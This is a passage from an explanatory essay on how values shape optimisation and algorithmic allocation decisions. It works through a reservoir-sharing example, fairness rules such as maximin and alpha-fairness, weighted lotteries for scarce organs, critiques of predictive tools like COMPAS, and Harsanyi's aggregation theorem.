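The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, extends these arguments to machine learning. She asks whether even a superhuman engineer, immune to commercial pressure, could build an algorithm without relying on values. A learning program applies patterns from known cases to new ones, so it can be wrong, and somebody has to decide how often errors are acceptable. Her example is a program that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 75 per cent would be tolerable if the program switched on office lights, but a self-driving car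 that must avoid pedestrians needs near-perfect accuracy.

One defence is that engineers can keep social values out by relying only on values that serve truth, such as accuracy and simplicity. Gabbrielle Johnson draws on the philosopher Helen Longino to argue that nobody can separate the two kinds cleanly. She cites the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Treating everyone alike was simpler, and the trials had ignored average sex differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, research showed that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have taken, and that many women were still impaired when they drove the next morning.

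A critic can answer that the dose was simply inaccurate for women, and that better science, by its own standards, would have fixed it. That seems right about Ambien. But no trial can look for every difference between groups of patients, and which differences researchers look for depends partly on whose injuries they most want to prevent.

Her longest example is COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Researchers then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, three reasonable standards of fairness generally cannot all hold: equally accurate scores in each group, equal rates of false alarms and equal rates of missed cases. Which standard to give up depends on how bad each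 kind of error is and who suffers it.

Jeffrey's reply could also be made for COMPAS, since it supplies a score and the judge makes the decision. Gabbrielle Johnson points to evidence that the scores sway judges, as one would expect from Douglas's point about authority. She allows that a computer might come closer than any human scientist to being an ideal reasoner who only updates probabilities, and she leaves open whether it could do so without values. Even if it could, Jeffrey's reply would apply to few programs, because most also classify people or trigger a decision.

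Her argument concerns induction, which goes beyond the evidence. An exact solver's search carries no inductive risk, because the formula, the yields and the 100 units together entail that A gets all the water and B gets none. The neutrality argument is therefore correct about the search. However, the yields and the supply are estimates, and somebody has to settle them, and much else, before the search can begin.

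### Where the choices are

Laufer and colleagues trace an optimisation from the first model to the use of its result and find choices with moral consequences throughout.

They start with the list of options. A model for setting a fine may treat the fine as one number that somebody is free to pick, and leave out the officials and procedures that produce fines in practice. In the reservoir example, the options are ways of dividing 100 units. They don't include mending the leaks in B's pipes or paying farmers in A to grow a crop that needs less water, so the program can't recommend either. How a problem is divided into parts also matters. If a transport authority first decides how many lanes to reserve for shared cars and only then sets the toll, it may miss how each choice affects the other.

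Values enter most obviously through the objective and the constraints, as the weights and the missing river showed, but they can also enter through measurement. Some proxies are less accurate for some groups, and an optimiser can make even ordinary measurement errors worse. Laufer and colleagues describe how investors who used optimisation to choose their portfolios put too much money into the assets with the largest estimation errors. Something similar could happen with twenty districts and rough estimates of their yields. A district might top the list because somebody overestimated its yield, and the others would lose water as a result.

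An engineer who lets a program approximate to save computing time can also affect who receives what. Large problems can take too long to solve exactly, so programs often stop at an answer within some fraction of the best score. Suppose the reservoir program may stop at any allocation that scores at least 90 per cent of the maximum of 300. Giving A 85 units and B 15 scores 270, the lowest score allowed, so B could receive anything from 0 to 15 units, depending on where the program stops.

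When people use the result, the word "optimal" can make it sound justified. Laufer and colleagues point out that replacing "maximise" with "minimise" also produces an optimal solution, which is the worst one by the original standard. They add that any decision can be the solution to some optimisation problem. A manager who has already promised A 63 units and B 37 can have a program minimise (a − 63)² + (b − 37)² and truthfully announce that her split is optimal. B's residents can use the neutrality argument to counter this trick by asking what the split is optimal for.

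### A value as the goal or as a limit

The same value can enter a model as the objective or as a constraint, and the results can be very different. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. Private companies could maximise profit under a contract that requires some service to low-income neighbourhoods, or a public agency could maximise access within a budget.

Suppose the city-centre routes earn a surplus of 6 million a year and each route to a poor neighbourhood loses 1 million. Ten such routes are possible, and the contract requires two. The company runs two and keeps 4 million. An agency that only has to break even runs six.

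The company stops at two because a third route would lower its score by 1 million, and exceeding the minimum adds nothing to its score. The same happens whenever promoting a value further would reduce the objective. If routes to poor neighbourhoods made money, the company would run them without any rule. The budget works the same way for the agency, which will spend the whole surplus if another route adds anything to its score. If the objective counts routes rather than passengers, the agency will pay for a sixth route that hardly anybody uses.

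A constraint is better suited to protecting something that nobody should trade away than to promoting something of which more is always better. Even with a weight of 2 on B's benefit, the reservoir program gives B no water, because water still adds more to the score in A. A minimum of 30 units guarantees B that amount, however high the yield in A. A constraint is therefore the better choice for drinking water, if B's residents have a right to it. Laufer and colleagues make the related point that a car built for safety alone would never leave its parking space, even though manufacturers advertise safety as their highest aim.

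A model can combine both forms by guaranteeing B a minimum and giving extra credit for water above it, but somebody still has to choose the minimum and the credit.

### Turning an aim into a problem

Many of these choices happen before anyone writes a formula. Laufer and colleagues cite Passi and Barocas (2019) on the connection between fairness and problem formulation, the task of turning a broad aim into a problem that a computer can solve.

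Suppose the agency wants to "reduce hardship during the drought". An analyst could maximise farm income, minimise the number of households without running water, or minimise the number of farms that go bankrupt. All are sensible readings of the aim, but they may favour different people. The analyst may choose farm income because the tax office has good records of it and nobody has counted the households without running water. The agency would then be putting farmers first because of the data it had, although nobody there had argued that it should.

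*Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) is about the people whom a formulation omits. Nokhiz and colleagues borrow the economic idea of an externality, a harm or benefit to somebody outside a decision. In one example, a company gives its employees separate time slots at the office water cooler to keep waiting times short. The schedule works, but colleagues stop meeting and lose the conversations through which they shared ideas and built trust. Nokhiz and colleagues count the employees as outsiders to the optimisation, even though it is about them, because the company never asked them.

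Their remedy adds a term for every pair of employees. The term lowers a schedule's penalty when the two share a slot and raises it when they do not, by amounts that reflect what their meeting is worth. The formula now takes account of these meetings, but it still values them by the employer's standard, counting conversations that help productivity. The employees wanted companionship, yet two friends who only talk about football would add nothing to the term.

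The method that Nokhiz and colleagues propose can reveal an omission, but they do not present it as a way to settle such conflicts. They say that weighing an hour's delay in building a road against the displacement of a household takes moral judgement. In the reservoir case, their method would direct the analyst to people who fish downstream of the dam, but she would still have to decide how many fish are worth a tonne of wheat.

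### Leaving the choice to others

An analyst could avoid many of these judgements by computing every Pareto-efficient option, showing how well each one meets each goal, and letting people with proper authority choose. This resembles Jeffrey's advice to report a probability and leave the decision to the physician and the vet. The irrigation study that traced the trade-offs between farm benefit and river flow took a similar approach.

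If the two districts' benefits are the only goals for the reservoir, the efficient options are all the ways of splitting 100 units of water between A and B. A plan that leaves 20 units in the river is not efficient, because one of the districts could have used them. If the river's flow is added as a third goal, that plan becomes efficient, since giving either district more would reduce the flow. The list of efficient options therefore depends on whose gains the analyst counts, and a council that chooses from the shorter list may never learn that it could have left water in the river.

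In whole units, there are 101 ways to split the water between two districts, and 5,151 if the river is included. All 5,151 are efficient, but no council can compare that many, so the analyst will show it perhaps five, and her selection will influence the result. The efficiency test also contains a mild value judgement, that a gain to one person is an improvement if nobody else loses. Most people accept this, but a strict egalitarian may not if the gain goes to the richer district.

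Some decisions must also be made too quickly for a menu of options. Nobody can hold a public debate each time a donor liver becomes available. A health service could still use a menu to choose the general rule, by comparing what different rules would do for many patients over a year.

Presenting the efficient options is worthwhile because it leaves the choice between A and B to people who can defend it in public. The analysis still depends on values, because the analyst chose which options, goals and measures to include.

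### If everything is value-laden

A sceptic might accept that every optimisation reflects values but ask why that matters. Deciding to study reservoirs reflects somebody's values, and so does preferring litres to gallons. If everything people do is value-laden, we learn nothing by calling an optimisation value-laden.

Rudner also found some arguments for his own conclusion far too weak. Some people argued that science involves values because somebody decided to have a science, or chose one problem over another, or because scientists are human and have preferences. Opponents could reply that such decisions come before the scientific method begins, or that a good scientist tries to resist such preferences. Gabbrielle Johnson likewise sets aside the influence of values on which problems people give to algorithms, because nobody disputes it. She and Rudner make a narrower claim, that evidence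 alone cannot settle certain decisions made during the work itself.

A claim of this kind is informative when it identifies a particular choice, an alternative that a reasonable person could have chosen given the same facts, and someone to whom the difference matters. The choice between litres and gallons fails this test because B gets the same water either way. Leaving out the river and planning for 100 units instead of 80 both pass. Other choices express a value but have no effect in this case. For example, guaranteeing A at least 30 units changes nothing because A gets all 100 anyway. Calculation can show which choices change the result.

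Calling a choice value-laden is also not a criticism of it. A minimum supply for B may be the best part of the model. Rudner concluded that scientists become more objective by being precise about the value judgements they make, and that ignoring those judgements leaves part of their method out of control. For the reservoir, that would mean publishing the allocation with a short statement that the agency counted a unit of benefit equally in both districts, gave no value to water in the river, and planned for 100 units despite only an even chance of getting them.

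## Why a computed allocation can still be wrong or unfair

The water agency could publish such a statement and then send all 100 units to district A. A resident of B might check the yields and the arithmetic, find no mistake, and still say that the agency had treated B unjustly. Experiments can test whether people object more to a decision when a computer made it, but deciding whether the resident is right requires moral argument. The best-known arguments were made before most of the programs existed.

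### Adding up different people's gains

The utilitarian objective treats a loss to one person and a larger gain to another in the same way as a visit to the dentist, where the person who bears the pain now is also the one spared worse pain later. Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, describes how utilitarians might arrive at this by imagining an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as his own, combines them into one system and satisfies as much of it as possible. Sharing out goods then becomes "efficient administration", much like a business deciding what to produce. Rawls objects that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

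The reservoir's objective has this form. Moving from an even split to the best option gives A another 150 units of benefit, while B loses 50. The score rises by 100, and no term in 3a + b reflects that the people who gain are different from the people who lose.

Rawls also objects that utilitarians have to count satisfactions he thinks people have no claim to. If some farmers in A enjoyed watching B go dry, a utilitarian would have to include their enjoyment in the sum.

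Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person no matter how much it would benefit others. He denies that society is a being that can accept a loss in one part for a gain in another. He writes that there are "only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives" (quoted in Essential Scholars, 2022). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that, for Nozick, these rights exist before any social contract and limit what institutions may do. On this view, a law that lets the agency move B's water would not settle whether the agency may morally do so.

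A constraint can express the view that an allocation should respect prior rights. If B holds an old right to 40 units, guaranteeing those units lowers the highest possible total benefit from 300 to 220. The view is less helpful when nobody has a prior right. For example, two patients waiting for a donated liver have no prior right to it, so neither can complain that the health service took it away.

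Utilitarians have a good answer to the charge that they ignore the separateness of persons. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, point out that the people who would gain are separate persons too, each with only one life. If B could veto every loss, the interests of A's residents would be ignored whenever helping them meant any loss to B. Most people accept some uncompensated losses, such as taxes on high incomes that fund help for people in need.

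Chappell and Meissner also deny that adding up people's welfare makes people interchangeable. A doctor with enough anti-venom for only one of two victims should not feel as indifferent as she would when choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. A utilitarian can recognise that, whichever victim the doctor saves, the other's death is regrettable for that person's own sake.

Refusing to add lives together can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a hospital's last supply of a drug could save either one patient who needs all of it or five patients who need a fifth each. An official who won't add lives together has no reason to prefer the five, and if she treats the one, four more people die than if she had treated the five.

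The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that ignoring tiny benefits can leave everyone worse off. It seems right to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. If a community of just over a million people faces this choice once for each member, choosing the year every time gives each person one extra year, while giving everyone else the extra minute every time would give each person about a million minutes, or nearly two years.

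Chappell and Meissner think this counts against ignoring the minutes even in a single case, because a minute for everyone is worth as much the first time as the millionth. A follower of Rawls can reply that the repeated case removes the feature Rawls objected to, because each person who loses the minutes also gets a year, whereas B gets nothing in return in the reservoir case.

Parfit himself suggested adding up people's gains but giving more weight to gains for those who are worse off. This would help B if its residents were poor. However, *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* argues that this approach fails in much the same way as utilitarianism, partly because it is also insensitive to people's competing claims. A new weight could give B more water, but Rawls's objection would remain because the method still adds up gains across people.

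### One organ and two patients

Two patients match the same donor liver equally well. The first can expect to gain 10.1 years of life from it and the second 10.0. A program that maximises years of life gives the liver to the first patient every time, although the difference is only about five weeks.

The philosopher John Broome developed a theory of fairness that explains how a computed allocation can be unfair. His 1990 paper *Fairness* defines a claim as a reason for giving someone a good that is a duty owed to that person. Fairness, on this theory, means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. A hospital might want to treat a surgeon first because she will save others, but that reason is not a duty owed to her, so it does not count as her claim.

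Piller stresses in *Treating Broome Fairly* that fairness in this sense is purely comparative, so giving the liver to neither patient would be perfectly fair, though a terrible waste. When a good is indivisible and should not be wasted, a lottery is second best. One patient still goes without, but each gets a chance that reflects the strength of her claim.

The right odds depend on what the patients have a claim to. If they have a claim to treatment, as Piller notes some would say, their claims are equal and the hospital should toss a coin. If they have a claim to a long life, the first patient's claim is slightly stronger, and her chance should be 10.1/20.1, or about 50.2 per cent. Either lottery lowers the expected gain by about 0.05 years, or 18 days. Broome accepts that benefits can outweigh fairness, so his theory does not automatically require a lottery. But 18 days is a small loss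 for giving the second patient almost an even chance instead of none.

An optimiser that counts only years will never pay that price. If p is the first patient's chance of getting the liver, the expected gain is

> 10.1p + 10.0(1 − p) = 10 + 0.1p

and this is highest when p = 1. Even if both patients stood to gain exactly 10 years, a coin toss would score no better than giving the liver to whoever came first in the file. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection to utilitarian theory in 1967.

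A modeller could meet Broome's objection by scoring the lottery as well as the years. For example, if p is one candidate's chance of being chosen, subtracting 0.25(2p − 1)² takes a quarter of a year off the score when the result is certain and nothing when the odds are even. The best value of p is then 0.55. The objection therefore applies to a particular objective, not to optimisation as such, though somebody would have to decide that fairness is worth a quarter of a year.

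Weighted lotteries look much worse when one claim is much stronger than another. If one patient has a 99 per cent chance of surviving with an organ and another has a 1 per cent chance, a weighted lottery gives the organ to the second patient one time in a hundred. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that in such a case "a great unfairness would occur". Broome cannot answer this objection just by saying that the benefit outweighs fairness here, because Hooker thinks the result itself would be unfair.

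In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose a partial lottery in response to Hooker. People with the strongest claims get the resource outright, people with the weakest get nothing, and a weighted draw decides among those near the cut-off.

A second argument for randomising is that predictions are uncertain. If the two liver predictions have independent errors of around two years each, the chance that the first patient stands to gain more is only about 51 per cent. The same error can also affect a person repeatedly. More than 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring software vendor, so a mistake about one applicant could lead many of them to reject her. Independent lotteries would at least give her a new chance at each company.

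Jain and colleagues tested partly random allocation on Swiss data from 2003. The aim was to offer job-search help to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year, with places for a quarter of the group. When the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, 63.3 per cent of those chosen were in the target group. Allocating half the places this way and the rest by lottery among people near the cut-off reduced that share by only 0.8 per cent.

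The lottery lost little accuracy partly because the predictions were not very good. About 44 per cent of the people in the data stayed unemployed that long, so choosing at random would have been right 44 per cent of the time. A lottery would lose more if the predictions were more accurate, and when livers are being allocated, even a small loss could mean deaths. Jain and colleagues limit their proposal to scarce goods. A court should not draw lots among defendants, because each is entitled to a judgement on her own case and is not competing with the others.

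Some critics say that nobody can measure the strength of claims well enough to set the odds. Sharadin's *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016) defends Broome against this objection. Jain and colleagues add that utilitarians face the same difficulty, since they also have to quantify things that are hard to measure.

### Options that no single score can rank

Sometimes more accurate numbers would not help. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good.

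Her example is a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet on taste alone. Someone who has tried both may find neither tastier. Suppose the two were exactly equal, and the person clearly prefers pie with whipped cream to pie without. Adding cream should then make the pie tastier than the sorbet. Often it doesn't, which means the pie and the sorbet were not equal.

A person may think that neither pie nor sorbet is better, and that adding cream improves the pie but still doesn't make it better than the sorbet. A single score cannot represent this judgment. If neither dessert scores higher, their scores are equal. Adding cream raises the pie's score, so the pie with cream must score higher than the sorbet, which contradicts the person's judgment.

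Chang argues that someone who has just tasted both desserts knows how they taste to her, so her difficulty in choosing isn't mere uncertainty. This is convincing for desserts but less so for a reservoir, where an official who can't decide may know too little about the people and fish that depend on it.

In the reservoir case, one plan leaves 10 units in the river and produces a farm benefit of 200. Another leaves 30 and produces 150. Reasonable people might value a unit in the river at anything from 1 to 4. At 1, the first plan wins by 210 to 180, and at 4 the second wins by 270 to 240. A repair that adds 2 to the first plan's farm benefit changes neither result, just as the cream did not settle the choice of dessert. Parity limits what a single score can settle, but a program could calculate with the whole range of weights and name a winner only when the same plan wins at every weight. People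 would still have to choose the range, and pick a plan when the program returned both.

Goodman, following Chang, thinks that people settle such cases by committing themselves to one option, and that it would be "unconscionable" to delegate that commitment to AI. His main example is the choice between rival definitions of fairness. The COMPAS case showed that several of these definitions cannot all hold at once. That does not prove they are on a par, since one might be clearly better for bail decisions and another for job interviews. Goodman accepts that a program can apply a definition once people have committed to it, so his argument is about who should set the objective.

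### Reasons, appeals and the word "optimal"

An allocation can also be objectionable because of how it was decided. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, imagine an American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a program that predicts each applicant's risk of an accident. A teenager rejected by the program can't appeal effectively because she doesn't know why it rejected her. Even if she is a dangerous driver, she can fairly complain that she can't check the data about her or explain why her case is different.

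Wang and colleagues define predictive optimisation as the use of machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes, where an organisation then uses those predictions to make decisions about them. The reservoir program does not fit this definition because people wrote its formula and it makes no predictions about individuals.

They searched 387 news reports, research papers, web pages and descriptions of modelling contests and found 47 possible examples. From these they chose eight that were still in use, had serious consequences and came with enough documentation to examine, including COMPAS and programs that predict child maltreatment, job performance and creditworthiness. They then looked in each for seven flaws:

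1. A correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college may rightly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring won't keep her there if she is moving to another city.
2. The program predicts a proxy. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data record whom the police arrest.
3. The training data come from a different population. Some places that use one American bail tool have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending found in its data, and courts there detained too many people.
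4. Individual lives are hard to predict. COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a formula with two inputs nearly matched its 137.
5. Performance differs between groups, and adjusting the algorithm does not remove the causes.
6. People cannot effectively contest the result.
7. People change their behaviour to suit the measure. A proposed American score for allocating kidneys favoured patients who would live longest after a transplant. It would have given people with kidney disease less reason to look after their kidneys, since their chances of a transplant were better if the kidneys failed early. This was one reason for its rejection.

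Wang and colleagues report some evidence for all seven flaws in all eight systems. Much of this evidence is partial, including all of it for the life insurance program. They also chose the eight systems for their importance, so the results do not show how common the flaws are in other systems. The pattern is still strong enough to support their practical conclusion that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it, rather than critics having to prove harm each time. They require less justification from a travel agency choosing whom to send advertisements than from a court choosing whom to detain.

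The sixth flaw, that people have no effective way to contest decisions, is the hardest to remove cheaply. To contest a decision, people need an explanation, access to the data about them and someone who can correct mistakes. All of this takes staff time, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and the scandal led the prime minister and his cabinet to resign. Wang and colleagues blame the lack of any effective way to contest the accusations.

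Calling an allocation "optimal" can make such safeguards seem unnecessary. An official who tells B's residents that the allocation is optimal is right about its score, but the residents are likely to hear that it is the best thing to do. If they then complain that the agency wronged them, they seem to be disputing the arithmetic, which is correct. The effect can be even stronger with a learned program. Wang and colleagues observe that its decision rules seem to reflect patterns in the world rather than anyone's opinion, so the method "seems to remove politics from policymaking".

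### Compared with officials and committees

B might not do better without the program. If the agency switched it off, a committee would divide the water. Members may favour the district where their friends farm, or give B less because nobody from B came to the meeting. They may not say, or even know, how much weight they give a farm's gain relative to a household's, so a resident who could check the program's formula, 3a + b, would have no equivalent for the committee's decision.

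Wang and colleagues concede much of this. Human judgement is costly, biased and inconsistent, and an official who decides case by case need not state any goal. Written rules are often crude, and governments rarely test whether they work. Organised groups can get themselves made eligible. Jain and colleagues note that judges often disagree with each other about the same case, and even with their own past decisions on similar ones. This inconsistency doesn't spread bad outcomes as a fair lottery would, because social biases tend to concentrate them on the same groups.

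There is also evidence that predictions can improve on human decisions. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues of decisions about whom to jail before trial. In the simulation, replacing judges' decisions with predictions cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime, and could reduce racial disparities at the same time. Critics of algorithms who ignore these results may be defending unnecessary jailing.

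The simulation did not settle how much crime prevention justifies jailing someone. In a study Narayanan also describes, Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to detain. A program can therefore be better than judges at choosing whom to jail as dangerous, even though neither should be making that choice.

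The best argument for a written objective is that it exposes the trade-off. Narayanan, who co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, agrees that traditional bureaucracies leave their values implicit while algorithmic ones have to state them. Bias is also easier to measure in one central program than in thousands of scattered decisions. An investigator can run the same case through the program twice and change only the district, which isn't possible with a committee's past decision.

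But even when an objective is written down, the public may not have seen or understood it. Narayanan argues that algorithms for organ transplants have put utilitarian aims ahead of others, such as what different patients deserve, without much public awareness or debate. He also doubts that people can state their values properly in advance. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators discover how much they value one goal against another only by choosing between particular policies. If so, the agency should start with 3a + b, compute an allocation, see what happens to B, and be ready to change the objective.

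Officials who can override the program can handle cases its designers did not foresee, such as a burst main in B. They can also bring back the bias that the program was supposed to remove. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties eased their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. A water agency should therefore record each override and the reason for it, so that B's residents can challenge those decisions too.

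## What the mathematics shows: one set of facts, several best answers

If the water agency publishes its objective, residents of district B can ask how much water a different objective would have given them. The answer comes from changing only the objective and keeping the same facts, which are 100 units of water and yields of 3 in district A and 1 in district B.

The agency maximised the total, which sent all the water to A and produced benefits of 300 and 0. If it multiplied the two benefits instead of adding them, the score would be 3a × b. The 3 is the same for every split, so only a × b matters, and because a and b add up to 100, their product is largest when both are 50. A's benefit is then 150 and B's is 50. Engineers call this rule proportional fairness. At this split, moving one unit of water lowers one district's benefit by 2 per cent and raises the other's by 2 per cent, so no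 move brings a bigger percentage gain than loss.

With each district treated as one person, maximin makes the smaller benefit as large as possible. While B's benefit is smaller than A's, sending B more water raises the smaller benefit, so the best split makes the two benefits equal (3a = b). A gets 25 units, B gets 75, and each has a benefit of 75.

The three rules also respond differently to new facts. If A's farmers doubled their yield to 6, maximizing the total would still give A all the water, and maximizing the product would still split it evenly. Maximin would cut A's share from 25 units to about 14. Both districts would then get a benefit of about 86, more than before, but A's farmers might still object to losing water because they had farmed better.

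### One parameter for inequality

All three rules belong to one family, called alpha-fairness. If uᵢ is the benefit to party i, the objective is

> maximise the sum of uᵢ¹⁻ᵅ / (1 − α), or the sum of log uᵢ when α = 1

According to *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018), these functions come from the economist Anthony Atkinson, who used them to rank distributions of income. The number α, which cannot be negative, expresses how strongly the objective counts against inequality. For the reservoir it gives these answers, rounded to whole units:

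| α | Water to A | Water to B | Benefit in A | Benefit in B | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (largest total) | 100 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| 1 (largest product) | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 2 | 37 | 63 | 110 | 63 | 173 |
| towards infinity (maximin) | 25 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 150 |

The parameter has a fairly concrete meaning, which *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) spells out. One more unit for the worse-off party makes up for a loss to the better-off party of

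> (better-off party's benefit / worse-off party's benefit)ᵅ

When A has 150 units of benefit and B has 50, the ratio is 3. One more unit for B is then worth a loss to A of up to 1 unit if α is 0, 3 units if α is 1, and 9 units if α is 2. Moving water from A to B always reduces A's benefit by 3 units for each unit B gains. This split is therefore the best option if α is 1. A program with α = 2 would send B more water, and one with α = 0 would take water away from B.

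Efficiency can't settle which value of α the agency should use, because an allocation that maximises α-fairness is always Pareto-efficient, as *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) notes. In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024), the manager of a shared energy system can adjust α, and raising it traces out part of the range of efficient options. But *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) observes that people often can't tell in advance which value suits their application.

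A well-known argument for α = 1 comes from the mathematician John Nash, who showed in 1950 that a short list of conditions on a reasonable bargain between two parties leads to the largest product of their benefits. But Nash counted each party's benefit only from the level it would have if the talks failed. Suppose that without a deal A could still pump 30 units for itself, worth 90, and B would get nothing. The program then maximises (3a − 90) × b, and the answer is 65 units for A and 35 for B. A gets 15 units more than before because it needs the deal less. This result may well predict how two districts would bargain, but that is a poor reason for calling it fair.

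Another family of rules uses a threshold, Δ, in place of α. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) describes one, proposed by Williams and Cookson, that follows maximin until fairness would reduce the total benefit too much, then switches to maximizing the total. For two parties, the score is the total if their benefits differ by Δ or more. Otherwise, it is twice the smaller benefit plus Δ. An official may find Δ easier to interpret than α, because Δ is a gap measured in units of benefit.

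In the reservoir case, equal benefits score 150 + Δ and giving everything to A scores 300, as long as Δ is no more than 300. The best answer jumps when Δ passes 150. A council that raised Δ from 149 to 151 would move 75 units of water from A to B, whereas a small change in α moves only a little water. Someone who chooses the threshold rule for its clarity should know about that jump before setting Δ.

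### What a limit costs

The agency might still maximize the total but guarantee B a minimum. If that minimum is 20 units, A gets 80 and the total falls from 300 to 260. Each further unit guaranteed to B lowers the total by another 2, because the unit would have yielded 3 in A but yields only 1 in B.

This 2 is the floor's shadow price. A constraint's shadow price is how much the best attainable score falls when the constraint tightens by one unit. Solvers for linear problems usually report shadow prices along with the answer, so an agency can see how much tightening each of its rules would lower the score. In larger models, a shadow price may hold only for small changes, since a bigger change can alter which other constraints affect the answer.

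A shadow price depends on the objective as well as on the limit. If the agency maximised the product, a floor of 20 would have a shadow price of zero, because B would already get 50.

The same is true of water for the river. Keeping one unit there leaves 99 for the districts to share. Total benefit then falls by 3 (from 300 to 297) if the agency maximizes the total, by 2 (from 200 to 198) if it maximizes the product, and by 1.5 (from 150 to 148.5) under maximin. The benefit lost by leaving water in the river therefore depends on how the agency thinks the districts should share the rest. Strictly, a shadow price is in units of the score, but a fall in a product can't be compared directly with a fall in a sum, so this comparison uses total benefit in all three cases.

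The objective also determines who bears the loss. Under maximizing the total, A bears the whole loss of 3. Under maximizing the product, A loses 1.5 and B loses 0.5, and under maximin each loses 0.75.

Suppose the people who fish downstream would gain 2.5 units of benefit from one more unit of water in the river. A council that compared this gain with the loss to farmers would refuse the extra water if the districts shared water to maximize total benefit, and grant it if they used either of the other rules. This comparison still adds up different people's gains and losses, which a council committed to maximin might not accept. Such a council would want to know how well off the people who fish are.

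### Compromises that no weights can reach

An official might prefer to help B with a weight instead of a floor. The program gives B nothing if the weight on B's benefit is just under 3, and all the water if it is just over 3. At exactly 3, every split that leaves the river dry scores 300, so the program could return any of them. No weight guarantees the split of 80 and 20 that the floor produced.

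A weighted sum can't select some options, even in a tie. For example, two towns might share one clinic. A site in either town gives that town a benefit of 10 and the other 0. A site halfway between them, on a bad road, gives each town 4. The options are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10).

If the first town's weight is w and the second's is 1 − w, the three sites have weighted totals of 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). One of the two weights is at least a half, so one of the sites in town totals at least 5, and the halfway site never wins. Maximin selects the halfway site because its smaller benefit is 4 and the others' is 0. Maximizing the product of the benefits also selects it, since its product is 16 and the others' is 0, and so does alpha-fairness for any α above about 0.24.

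If the halfway site gave each town 6, weights between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. A compromise is impossible to select with any weights only when it falls short of the straight line between the extremes. In that case, how the goals are combined matters, whatever the weights.

An analyst who wants to leave the decision to a council should offer it all three sites, because all three are Pareto-efficient. But if she looks for options by solving the problem repeatedly with different weights, she will never find the halfway site. She can find it by adding a constraint that the second town's benefit be at least 1, then maximising the first town's benefit.

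A utilitarian can reply that the halfway site should be rejected because it produces 8 units of benefit, while either of the other sites produces 10. If the towns want to be fair, they can toss a coin for the clinic. This gives each town an expected benefit of 5, which is better for both than the certain 4 each would get from the halfway site.

### What Harsanyi proved

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi turned this kind of reasoning into a general argument for adding up people's utilities. His argument measures utility by people's choices between lotteries, a method John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed. If someone is indifferent between getting one outcome for certain and a coin toss between two others, her utility for the certain outcome is halfway between her utilities for the other two. If her choices are consistent in certain ways, she always prefers the lottery with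 the higher expected utility.

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, as stated in Pivato's *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, assumes that society's preferences between lotteries are consistent in the same ways as its members' preferences, and that society follows its members when they all agree. Society must then rank the options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

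The clinic example shows why, if its benefits are utilities of this kind. Both towns prefer a coin toss between the two in-town sites to the halfway site, so society must prefer it too. But a society that maximises expected utility can't value a coin toss above the better of its two results. So one of the in-town sites must be at least as good as the coin toss, and therefore better than the halfway site.

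An opponent can reject either assumption. One is that society should follow its members whenever they agree about a gamble. Someone who cares about how people end up may object that one town will certainly have no clinic after the coin toss, even though both towns wanted to take the chance. The other is that a society can't value a coin toss above both results, which Peter Diamond would reject for the sake of fairness. Harsanyi's theorem shows what the assumptions imply, and people who dislike the conclusion can treat it as a reason to doubt the assumptions.

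Accepting both assumptions doesn't settle how to divide the water, because the theorem doesn't specify the weights or how utility relates to crops or water. If people in A and B don't mind risk, their utilities rise in proportion to benefit, and with equal weights the sum of utilities is largest when the benefits are 300 and 0. If they are cautious and each doubling of benefit adds the same amount to their utility, their utilities are the logarithms of their benefits, and the same sum is largest when the benefits are 150 and 50. Harsanyi's argument is compatible with both the first and third rows of the table, depending on how people feel about risk.

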